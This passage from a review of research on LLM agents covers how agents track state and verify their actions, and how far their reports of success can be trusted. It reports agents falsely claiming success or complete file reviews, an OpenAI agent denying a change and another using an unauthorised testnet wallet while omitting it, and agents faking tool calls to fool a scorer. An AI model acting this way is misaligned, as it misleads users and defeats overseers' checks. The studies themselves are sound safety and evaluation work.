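| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 76% | 0.49 | 40 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 80% | −0.13 | 21 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 69% | −0.23 | 28 | 26% |

All four models usually named a problem in the week it began, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek named problems slightly sooner than the others, yet on average they did worse than a rule that ignores every symptom. Differences in noticing problems evidently don't explain the differences in cost.

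The models wasted money in different ways. On seed 25, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, but then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way. On each of the nine seeds where Claude scored below the rule, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it trailed, although about nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the seeds with a spike in freight rates, it never fixed its rate, even though it mentioned the spikes.

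Long disruptions were the hardest to handle. On seeds where port congestion overlapped with a rise in demand for several weeks, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly. On seeds with short, separate shocks, the models ran out in 7% to 24% of those weeks.

Claude's run on seed 1 shows how hard it can be to locate the mistake. Claude recognised the port congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had nothing on the shelf and 104 units in transit. It described these as four to five weeks of cover and ordered nothing. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a case of freezing. But a sea order placed in week 22 would have arrived in week 25, when the port cleared and the trapped units landed anyway. At the raised demand of about 30 a week, those 104 units were enough for the two weeks that remained. Only air freight could have arrived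 sooner, and it would have cost $15 a unit to avoid a loss of $20. The more expensive mistakes probably came earlier, and Deb and Krishnan warn that an empty shelf can result from an order placed weeks before.

The same warning applies to the knowing-doing rate as a whole. All four models ran out of stock more often in the weeks they diagnosed than in the weeks they missed (34% compared with 19% for Claude), presumably because severe trouble is easier to notice, so the researchers don't rank models by this rate.

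The measure of belief may also be unreliable. A rationale that names the port gets full credit even if the agent badly misjudges how long the congestion will last, and the right order depends on that duration. False alarms carry no penalty, so an agent that named all six factors every week would have a perfect detection score. Some of what looks like bad control could be a poor estimate of the state that this measure is too coarse to detect. The researchers list further limits: one run per model and seed, one product, one prompt, and a grading model that can read only what the agent wrote.

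Every agent had the same dashboard, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of a better one. The reference policy never buys a briefing or an audit, so it achieves its lower costs using only the free symptoms. Showing agents the hidden factors would give an upper limit on the value of seeing more, but Deb and Krishnan leave that to future work.

### A puzzle box seen in three ways

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) did change what the agent could see. The agent had to solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle that researchers also give to people and animals. This one has four moving parts on a wooden board, two that slide and two that rotate. Each part has two positions and may be locked, depending on the positions of the others. The agent chooses a part, a robot arm tries to move it, and the agent gets a new observation. It has 20 moves to work out the hidden dependencies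 and release the target part. As with the silent file deletion, the agent needs to find out whether its last action did anything.

The agent was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It had ten trials in each of three conditions, always with the same starting position and the same description of the layout. In the first condition it saw a colour photograph before each move. In the second it also received a depth image, which records how far away each point is. In the third it received a list of the true position of every part instead of images.

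The agent solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials in all three conditions. It reached its eighth success by the 11th move with colour photographs and by the 15th with the exact list. The depth images mostly fell in between. The researchers therefore mean speed when they call the photographs "best" and the true state "worst". This is weak evidence that accurate observations slow the agent down, because each condition had only ten trials and the difference between 11 and 15 moves depends on a single trial in each condition.

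There is better evidence that o1 used the exact list poorly. A simple strategy modelled on how people solve such puzzles also received the list. It succeeded in every trial and reached 80% within nine moves. The list contained enough to solve the puzzle quickly, so o1's failures in that condition can't be due to missing information.

The researchers also checked how often o1 misjudged the result of its own move. The average was about 22% of steps with colour photographs, 27% with added depth and 5% with the exact list. The last figure is the strangest, because the list gave the agent the correct answer and it still described changes that contradicted it. A runtime that reports the true state after every action would remove most of these errors but apparently not all.

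### When wrong observations help

A photograph could reveal something about the mechanism that a list of positions leaves out, so Zenkri and Brock tested whether the misreadings themselves were helping by moving the puzzle into a simulation without images. GPT-4o, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, received the positions as text, but the software sometimes reported the opposite of what the model's action had done. The researchers tried seven probabilities of a false report, from 0 to 60%, with 30 trials each.

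GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at roughly two-thirds, about 2.85 times as high, when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as the share of false reports increased further.

If an action is as likely to work as to fail, a report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information, compared with one bit for an accurate report. Knowing more about the box is therefore very unlikely to explain why the agent did better. The researchers argue that false reports helped by breaking up repetition. When a part doesn't move, an accurate observation is identical to the previous one, and the model tends to try the same moves again. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained loops when the reports were accurate, and the proportion was about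 26% lower when 40% of reports were wrong. Trials with loops also tended to fail more often.

This is a correlation, and Zenkri and Brock present the loops as a possible mechanism. The simulation used a different model from the physical experiment, so it can't directly explain what happened with the robot. All the models came from one company and were already out of date, and the physical box had only one layout. A useful test would keep the reports accurate and make the agent's choices more random. If that helped as much, a runtime could detect repeated sequences and prompt the agent to try something else, without giving it false reports.

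The researchers conclude that an agent's success rate may depend as much on a chance combination of flawed perception and flawed reasoning as on skill at solving problems. The robot's misreading of the box happened to interrupt its other error, going round in circles. An engineer who improved only the camera could therefore see the robot perform worse and wrongly blame the new camera.

### Bad moves with everything in view

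Okcu and colleagues removed hidden information by giving their agent the full map before every move. The agent, the small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. In three of the failures they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

They also interrupted the model as it reasoned and asked for its preferred move. Its preference changed from a good move to a bad one at 161 points. In 66 of those cases, all six of the model's answers about the current state were still correct, so it had changed its preference without any detectable error about the grid.

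Their estimates of R and I are less solid. Letting the model reason before it moved reduced R from 0.467 to 0.268 and raised I from 0.214 to 0.314, on a scale without natural units. They calculated both from the model's belief, which they read from its internal activations, and its preferences, which they inferred from its moves. After reasoning, the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The exact location read from the activations was right 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. The rise in I may only mean that the activations became harder to read. It can't mean that the agent needed to see more, because the whole map was in the prompt.

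### Separating the belief from the choice of action

One remedy for agents that make poor use of what they have seen is to make them write down their beliefs before they choose an action. Agent-BRACE, the pair of models that Singh and colleagues trained, does this at every step. The belief model updates the list of labelled claims using the goal, the previous list and the latest observation. The action model then receives the goal, the new list and the same observation, but not the history. In one cooking game, the agent stands in a pantry with a closed door to the south, and the list marks the south exit as "possible". After the agent opens the door, the label changes to "confirmed", while the location of a cookbook it hasn't seen stays "unknown".

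The table breaks down the comparison with the single model that chooses actions directly from the history, as the percentage of games won.

| Game | Qwen2.5-3B, direct | Qwen2.5-3B, Agent-BRACE | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest (find and use objects across several rooms) | 56.0 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Treasure (find an object in a maze) | 67.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 81.0 |
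| Cooking (follow a recipe) | 51.5 | 58.5 | 75.5 | 69.0 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | not reported | not reported | 27.9 | 30.7 |

For the first three games, the models had trained only on Quest, so the gains on Treasure are fairly impressive. The exception is Cooking, where the pair with Qwen3-4B did worse than the directly trained model and no better than untrained Qwen3-4B, which won 69.5%. Agent-BRACE also took more steps on average in these games.

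During training, another language model compared the belief model's claims with the true state of the game and rewarded accuracy, which an ordinary deployment couldn't do. When the researchers removed this reward and a related one for keeping the list up to date, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 79.3% to 75.3%. But its score on Cooking rose from 69.0% to 82.0%, so rewarding accurate beliefs evidently doesn't always produce a more successful agent.

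An explicit belief can help an agent keep track of what it has observed and infer what follows from it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* tests these two benefits separately by letting models query a tracking program. One version of the program recorded only what the agent had seen. Another also listed the places where an unseen object could still be, and agents consistently did better with it. When some hiding places were more likely than others, adding the probabilities helped agents find objects sooner, though success rates were similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little on two games it could already mostly solve, but a good deal on a grid game in which it saw only part of the map.

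Some of this improvement came from new information. In one game, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that the software had placed in the dustbin, and it ran out of moves while searching more obvious places. With the tracker, it found the egg because the researchers had given the tracker a list of the places where the game can put eggs. Somebody would have to gather similar facts about a company's file server before a tracker could provide them.

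A list of beliefs can't settle whether report.txt still exists after a blank terminal without a new observation. It can at most mark the deletion as "probable", which gives the agent a reason to look. Agent-BRACE also discards the history, so if the belief model drops a fact or records it wrongly, the action model can't go back to the original observation. And a good list doesn't help an agent that ignores it, as gpt-oss-20b did when it walked into walls it had just reported.

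These experiments don't measure the value of better observation in general. In the lockbox experiment, which comes closest, the exact list cut o1's misreadings from 22% to 5%, but o1 still solved eight boxes in ten. Accurate reports might help a newer model more, and they may matter more in tasks where misreading is the main cause of failure. The figures also cover only the benefit to the agent. A person reviewing the trials afterwards would easily spot a loop with the exact list, but a log with 40% of its outcomes reversed would make the same repeated moves look like progress.

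## A browser agent's reports checked against the page

Many people who use an agent see only its final message, not its observations or its log. In 2026 a researcher working alone tested how far such messages can be trusted by running a browser agent (a language model that operates web pages) 160 times. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each made 20 attempts at each of four tasks. Both were much less capable than the strongest models of that year.

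Before each task, the researcher defined what the page should show after a success, and never told the agent. When the agent stopped, the test software determined the outcome by comparing the page with this condition, and stored the agent's claim separately. Each run was a success, an honest failure (the agent admitted that it had failed), or a silent failure (the agent failed but reported success). The table gives the silent failures.

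| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Element count | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete to one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All four tasks | 50 of 80 | 41 of 80 |

In total, 91 of the 160 runs were silent failures, and the agent never reported that it had failed. In five of Mistral's deletion runs, the agent reached its step limit without reporting anything, so the researcher's claim that every failure was labelled a success is slightly too strong. The remaining 64 runs succeeded.

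The researcher also argues that neither model is simply more reliable, because gpt-oss did worse at counting and much better at deletion. The difference in deletion is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference in counting could easily be due to chance. Only two of the 40 counting runs succeeded, and if the models were equally good, both successes would go to the same model about half the time. The figures are therefore also consistent with gpt-oss being the more reliable model.

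### What a report of success is worth

A claim of success that is as probable after a failure as after a success leaves the reader's belief unchanged, like the report that always reads "done". The claims in this experiment were almost as uninformative. Of the 160 runs, 64 succeeded, so a reader who knew that rate should have started with a 40% belief that any given run had succeeded. The agent reported success in all 64 of those runs, but also in 91 of the 96 that failed. A report of success was therefore about 1.05 times as likely after a success as after a failure, which raises the reader's belief from 40% to 41%. The increase comes entirely from the five failed runs in which the agent reported nothing.

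A reader could have judged these runs much more accurately by looking only at which task the agent had attempted than by believing its messages. The login always worked, while counting worked 5% of the time.

Supervisors often count the failures that agents admit. Here the count would have been zero, which is also what a perfect agent would produce.

### Logging in and out again

Before this comparison, the researcher had spent most of the effort on the login task with a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, run by the hosting company Groq. The agent had to enter a username and password on a practice site and submit them. It succeeded if the page's "Login" link changed to "Logout". The agent saw the page's visible text and a numbered list of the elements it could use, and it wrote a reason for each action.

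In a typical failure, Llama entered the username and password, clicked the login button, and was logged in. It correctly noted that the Logout link was present and that this indicated a successful login, but then it clicked the link and logged itself out. The Login link reappeared, and the agent ended with the report "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

The page showed the true state at every step, and Llama had interpreted it correctly just before the click. Mistral described the same link in almost the same words and stopped there. Llama's first mistake was therefore to choose the wrong action, as when gpt-oss-20b walked into walls it had just reported. Its second was to draw the wrong inference from the page, since a Login link is good evidence that the user is logged out.

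Llama failed silently in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%. The rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60%, and the researcher concludes that no single failure rate describes the task. But most sessions had only ten runs, and a constant rate of 38% would produce about that much variation by chance.

In 81 runs without deliberate interference, across all three models, every success took three steps and every silent failure took four. The last step in each silent failure was the click on Logout.

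Logout happened to be the first element on the agent's numbered list. The researcher moved it to fourth place by adding three decoy links at the top of the page, and Llama then failed in none of 26 runs. If the failure rate had still been 38%, the chance of that would be about four in a million. Position can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral never clicked the link even when it was first. The researcher thinks the decoys did not fix the agent's underlying fault and only moved the harmful link away from where the agent tended to click. Another change of layout could bring the failure back.

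Embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, also have trouble stopping once they reach their goal. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported that it was done, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes, so a stronger model can largely avoid the problem. Moving around after reaching the goal is usually less harmful than clicking Logout.

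### When the session visibly broke

The researcher also ran the login task with a deliberate fault. Halfway through, the software deleted the site's cookies and reloaded the page, which ended the session and brought back the login page. Mistral reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. An agent's report of success is much more credible if the agent usually reports its failures.

The researcher's explanation is that agents admit obvious failures and miss subtle ones. The Llama runs don't fit this perfectly, because the Login link came back in plain view there too, and the agent called it a sign of success. A whole login page is harder to overlook than one link, but the models also differed, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

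One researcher wrote the software, ran it and checked the results, and nobody else had repeated the work before publication. Each of the eight pairings of task and model had only 20 runs, so only large differences mean much. The researcher had earlier claimed that browser agents in general undo their own work in this way, but retracted the claim after two tasks built to reproduce the failure did not do so in ten runs.

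Groq has since withdrawn Llama-3.3-70B from its service. This ended a plan to add a check after each action and measure the difference, because the two remaining models log in without trouble. The researcher considers the 38% figure impossible to reproduce. That may be too pessimistic, since Meta published the model's weights and others can run it on their own machines, although a different server might give a different rate.

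### False reports from stronger models

Larger studies confirm that agents often report success falsely, including agents built on some of the strongest models of 2026, but they also show that agents sometimes admit failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended with a false claim of success, such as telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Another 44% ended with an honest admission or a handover to a person, and the rest were ambiguous.

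These reports carry some information. If every successful conversation ended with a claim of success, and ambiguous endings did not count as claims, a claim would raise the probability of success from about 82%, the rate across all conversations, to about 93%. The share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the failures Advani inspected, it reasoned about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

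False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and may have differed in other ways.

A second collection of runs came from older models, including GPT-4o, on tasks in everyday apps such as email and shopping. These agents finished by writing "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani left them out. The other two designs wrote "success" in 76% of the failed runs that had an explicit status. The share was highest on the easiest tasks, where agents often stopped after a few calls that only read data.

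Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on recent models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The files fit into every model's context, and all the tools worked. Software checked the transcripts and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else. The table covers the eight proprietary models, and its last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent left at least one file unopened.

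| Model | Runs in which it opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
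| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which had 40 because it refused the three jobs involving code. Across all twelve models, agents left a file unopened in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened file. If every agent that opened all the files also said so, an explicit claim of a complete review would raise the probability that the review was complete from 32% to 47%, so the claim would still be false more often than true.

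Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Having the agents delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but it didn't make the agents more honest about incomplete ones. Across the six models in that experiment, between 83% and 100% of incomplete reviews still failed to disclose the gap. The more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no better at disclosing it.

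These percentages are not general rates of dishonesty. The researchers designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the jobs mostly against Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. The experiment also doesn't test whether the work is correct, so an agent that opens every file but misunderstands them would pass.

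OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists pretending to have completed a task among the most common failures, and reports that GPT-5 deceived users less than earlier models did. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks well before GPT-5.6, yet the three GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews. They suspect that training rewards reports for looking finished, but they did not test this.

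The developers' own figures can look much better. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the model wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40% of all its runs. Both figures can be right because the tasks and the definitions of a dishonest report differ. A low rate in a system card is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will report on a long and tedious job.

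In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents gave false or incomplete accounts of their work. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra denied making a change that it had made during an internal coding task, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A research model finished another coding task with test cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use, and its final report left out where the funds came from, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. Neither case shows how often such misreporting happens, and The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that OpenAI had said the same of six similar cases it published in September.

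### A check fixed in advance and hidden from the agent

Advani had five models, under several sets of instructions, read transcripts and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64 on the customer-service conversations, and giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

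The judges were apparently responding to confident language. They usually rated honest failures as worse than false successes, so a company that graded its agents with such a judge would reward the wrong ones. A simple program that counts words and phrases did better, scoring about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious tenth of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, it did worse when moved from airline to retail tasks, and an agent could learn to avoid the phrases that trigger a flag. For work where mistakes have serious consequences, Advani recommends comparing the agent's account directly with the environment state.

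Smyth and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but gave it a much easier job. Software had already established which files the agent had opened, so the judge only had to decide from the wording whether the agent had admitted the gap.

The browser experiment used no judge. Because the researcher had fixed the condition beforehand, it couldn't change to suit the final page. Llama in effect chose its evidence after the fact, so it could cite the Login link as proof of a login. A rule written before the run, requiring the Logout link to be present, gives the right answer in all of those cases.

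Hiding the check from the agent also matters, as one of the researcher's mistakes shows. In an early round with deliberate faults, the software accidentally put a description of the fault into the agent's prompt at the step where the agent would otherwise have gone wrong. Three conditions then produced no silent failures, and for a few hours the researcher believed the faults were protecting the agent.

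More capable agents may tamper with the check itself. Smyth and colleagues, summarising METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, report that the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts clearly contained faked tool calls. Hiding the condition would not have been enough, because the agents could alter the record the scorer would read. Whoever runs the check has to read the environment state, or a log of it, from somewhere the agent can't write to.

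A condition on the final state also tests only what its author thought to include. A Logout link shows that someone is logged in, but not to which account. In the cryptocurrency case, a check that the agent had completed its task would have passed, since The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the problem was whose funds the model used. OpenAI discovered this only on 25 September, three months later. To find it, someone had to examine the agent's steps as well as the result.

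## Checking the state after each step of a task

Checking the state after each step lets the agent correct a mistake before building on it. A check at the end of a run can keep people from believing a false report, but it comes too late to help the agent. After each action, the runtime reads the environment state without relying on the action's own output, and a program or model compares the reading with what the agent expected. The agent then continues, repairs the step or stops.

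After the agent runs a command to delete report.txt, the folder should no longer contain that file. The command prints nothing, so the runtime lists the folder. If the file is gone, the agent continues. If it is still there, the agent can check the name it typed and try again. If the runtime can't open the folder, the agent doesn't know whether the file is still there, and repeating the deletion would be a guess.

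As in the browser experiment, the expectation has to predate the reading.

### Planning in statements about the state

Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, build an agent around such expectations. They call each one a predicate, meaning a true-or-false statement in ordinary language about how the environment should look, such as "The agent's inventory contains a metal pot". Their agent plans a series of predicates instead of a series of actions. A predicate that passes a check against the latest observation becomes a "certified state". Four operators do the work:

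| Operator | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE | The current certified state and the goal | The next predicate to make true |
| REALIZE | The current certified state and the next predicate | An action |
| VALIDATE | The remaining predicates and the new observation | k, the number of consecutive predicates that now hold |
| REPLAN | The current certified state, the goal and the record of the run | A new list of predicates |

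Before acting, the agent applies PROPOSE repeatedly until the list reaches the goal. It then takes one action at a time. If k is zero, the agent tries a different action for the same predicate. REPLAN replaces the rest of the list only after a fixed number of failures. If k is one or more, the agent moves k places down the list. One action can satisfy several predicates, as when a single program calculates both an athlete's average pace and the total distance.

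In the formal definition, only VALIDATE reads raw observations, so the agent can't adjust its target to fit what it has just seen. In the implementation, however, REALIZE also reads a list of earlier failures in every test environment and a description of the current room in one of them.

Jeong and colleagues prove that the next certified state depends only on the current one and the remaining plan. Their proof assumes that the environment's response depends on nothing else in the history, which is much of what needs to be proved. This assumption can fail because a certified state is a belief that has passed a check, and it covers only what the predicates mention. If an early command also deleted a file that no predicate mentions, the certified states would be the same as if the file still existed, but a later step that needs the file would fail.

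### A failed check

In this invented example, an agent has to boil water in ScienceWorld, a text-based game in which agents carry out simple science experiments. The events follow the rules that Jeong and colleagues used for the game.

| Predicate to make true | Action | Observation | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory contains a metal pot | Pick up the pot | An error message | 0 |
| The inventory contains a metal pot | Open the cupboard | The cupboard is open and holds a metal pot | 0 |
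| The inventory contains a metal pot | Pick up the pot | The pot is in the inventory | 1 |
| The water has been heated to a boil | Turn on the stove under the filled pot | The stove is on | 0 |
| The water has been heated to a boil | Wait, then examine the water | The water is boiling | 1 |

The game rejects the first action, so ordinary software returns zero without calling a model. The rejection and its reason go into the list of failures, and REALIZE tries another action. Opening the cupboard is useful, but it counts as a failed attempt because the pot is not yet in the inventory. This may be one reason the agent gets 30 attempts at each predicate in ScienceWorld, compared with three in the other environments.

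After the agent turns on the stove, a language model has to decide whether the water has boiled. A careless model might wrongly answer "yes" because a hot stove normally boils water, even though the observation doesn't mention boiling. The agent would then move on to the final predicate, that the task score has reached 100. Software checks this predicate against the game's real score and would return zero. The agent would learn that something was wrong, but not that the mistake was in the previous step.

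### What does the certifying

The check is more independent in some environments than in others. In TravelPlanner, where the agent assembles a trip within a budget, Python code does all the checking. In ScienceWorld, software checks for finished tasks and refused actions, and a language model judges everything else. A language model also judges most steps in the three question-answering benchmarks: AssistantBench, which requires web research, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

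The judging model is normally the same model that proposed the predicate and chose the action. Its evidence is still partly independent, because the observation comes from the game or a retrieved page. But if the model is wrong about what boiling looks like in the game, it may make the same mistake when it acts and when it checks. In ScienceWorld, the judge also receives the change in score after the action, a hint that a company's file server would not provide.

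The AssistantBench check is weaker. The model reads the web pages and writes a finding, and another call judges whether the finding adequately addresses the step. After two rejections, the software accepts any finding with some substance, so a "certified" step in this benchmark may be one that the check rejected twice.

Jeong and colleagues found that when the goal was certified, the final answer was correct 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. When the agent ran out of attempts and had to answer anyway, it was right only 41% and 19% of the time. Certification is far more reliable than the browser agents' reports of success, but many certified answers on MuSiQue were still wrong.

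### Did the checks improve the results?

The agent scored higher overall than every method Jeong and colleagues compared it with. F1 in the table measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best alternative | With State-Centric Decision Process | Estimate without VALIDATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Trips that meet every constraint | 44.4% | 65.6% | not given |
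| AssistantBench | Accuracy | 28.3 | 31.8 | 19.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Average score | 47.9 | 59.2 | 15.7 |
| HotpotQA | F1 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 16.2 |
| MuSiQue | F1 | 43.8 | 51.9 | 10.1 |

The large gain on TravelPlanner comes mostly from filtering the agent's options rather than from checking after each step. Before every choice, the agent's software removes all options that break a constraint the official evaluator will test, so any option the model picks will pass those tests. With the same small Gemini model, the new agent produced an acceptable trip 61.7% of the time, compared with 15% for the best alternative without this filter. This is good evidence for restricting an agent's options when someone can write down all the rules, but it is little evidence about agents that have to discover the results of their actions.

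ScienceWorld is a better test. The agent was about two points ahead of the best alternative on short tasks and about 16 points ahead on long ones, which fits the idea that checks matter more when an error can spoil more later steps. The other methods' scores come from earlier papers, and for two of those methods it is unclear where the separate figures for short and long tasks come from. The gap still widens from short to long tasks without those two methods.

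The last column of the table is weaker evidence for checking than it looks, because Jeong and colleagues never ran the agent without VALIDATE. They instead multiplied each score from the recorded runs by the share of certified steps that had passed at the first attempt. This gives the agent no credit for a step that failed its first check, even if the check was mistaken or the final answer would have been right anyway. On HotpotQA, this calculation puts the unchecked agent at 16.2, although simpler search methods using the same model, GPT-4o, score about 35. Jeong and colleagues think the real loss would be even larger, because errors would spread to later steps, but the HotpotQA figure suggests that their estimate of the loss is already too high.

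The estimates for the other mechanisms come from similar calculations. Without REPLAN, the ScienceWorld score would fall to 27.5, and if each action could certify only one predicate, it would fall to 32.0. On AssistantBench, where most tasks finished on the original plan, removing REPLAN would lower the score by about seven points.

The record of certified steps also helps developers see where a run stalled. Failed MuSiQue runs typically ended with 60% to 64% of the necessary facts certified. About 76% of the failures happened because the search missed the right paragraph. In those cases, VALIDATE could reject an unsupported answer, but the agent lacked the evidence to give a better one.

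### When the new state is not enough

An agent can receive an accurate observation after every action and gain very little from it. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 102 problems from Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan. If a separate program found the plan invalid, the model started over without being told why. In the other condition, the model made one move at a time in a simulator, saw the result of each move, and could reset at any time. The limit in both conditions was 180 seconds per problem.

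The model solved 65 problems with complete plans and 68 step by step, while a conventional planning program solved 87. Working step by step took about 255,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solution, 5.7 times as many as with complete plans.

After each move, the simulator returned the complete new arrangement of the blocks and a flag showing whether the goal had been reached. Göbel and colleagues leave this out when they attribute the small gain to feedback that confirmed only that a move was allowed. The agent lacked any sign of progress, because the flag stays at "no" until the last move, whether the earlier moves were useful or wasted. On six problems the agent gave up because it judged the problem unsolvable, but the same model had found valid plans for four of these when it wrote complete plans.

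The small difference may have other causes. The model knew all the simulator's rules and could in principle have predicted every arrangement the simulator returned, whereas the ScienceWorld agent could not work out what was in a closed cupboard by reasoning. The complete plans also had an outside check, and when that method succeeded, it usually needed only about two attempts. The model tried each problem once per condition, so a difference of three problems could easily be due to chance.

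Programmers' tools give much more specific feedback. A compiler error usually identifies the line that the compiler rejected, and a failing test might report that a function returned 45 instead of the expected 40. Göbel and colleagues argue that this specificity is why coding agents benefit so much from feedback. The argument is plausible, but it relies on earlier research because they did not run a coding agent themselves. Their claim that such feedback can't be misinterpreted goes too far, since a test may itself contain a mistake.

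They suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each move, which would test their explanation directly. Using a simple count of misplaced blocks as the estimate would discourage some necessary moves, because in Blocksworld an agent often has to take apart a stack that looks nearly right.

The predicates of the State-Centric Decision Process resemble small tests because each one describes a desired result before the agent acts. They also give the agent intermediate goals, which the Blocksworld agent had to track itself. Without such a structure, an agent may repeat itself even when it receives accurate feedback, as GPT-4o did in the simulated lockbox.

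### Checking a model of the environment against the record

An agent can also check whether it understands how its environment works. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four variants of an agent on these games. The agent was built on Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and running programs. All four variants could write code at any time, but their prompts set different requirements.

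The scores below are averages over the 25 public games. A score is higher when the model completes levels in fewer actions, relative to first-time human players. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Variant | What the agent had to do | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, xhigh | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | Describe the game's rules in words | 34.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
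| Executable | Also maintain a program that simulates the game and plans moves | 33.5 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 69.7 |
| Simplification | Also simplify the program when prompted | 30.6 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| Verification | Also make the program reproduce every recorded screen | 39.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

To verify its program, the agent runs a supplied tool that replays every recorded attempt. The tool sets up the starting position in the agent's simulation, repeats the recorded actions, and compares the simulated screen with the real one after each action, ignoring intermediate animation. All 64 × 64 cells must match. A second tool runs the agent's planner on each completed level and checks that the resulting solution works in the simulation.

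A program that passes the replay matches everything the agent has seen so far, but it can still be wrong about a move the agent has never tried. A mismatch is more informative because it proves that part of the program is wrong and shows where its prediction first went wrong.

The verification variant came first in all four settings. If the variants were equally good, this would happen by luck only about once in 256 times, so the advantage is probably real. The lead over the simplification variant varied from 0.6 to 8.6 points. Requiring an executable simulation did not reliably help by itself. With GPT-5.5, the executable variant did worse than the textual one in both settings, perhaps because the agent put effort into the program that it could have put into the game.

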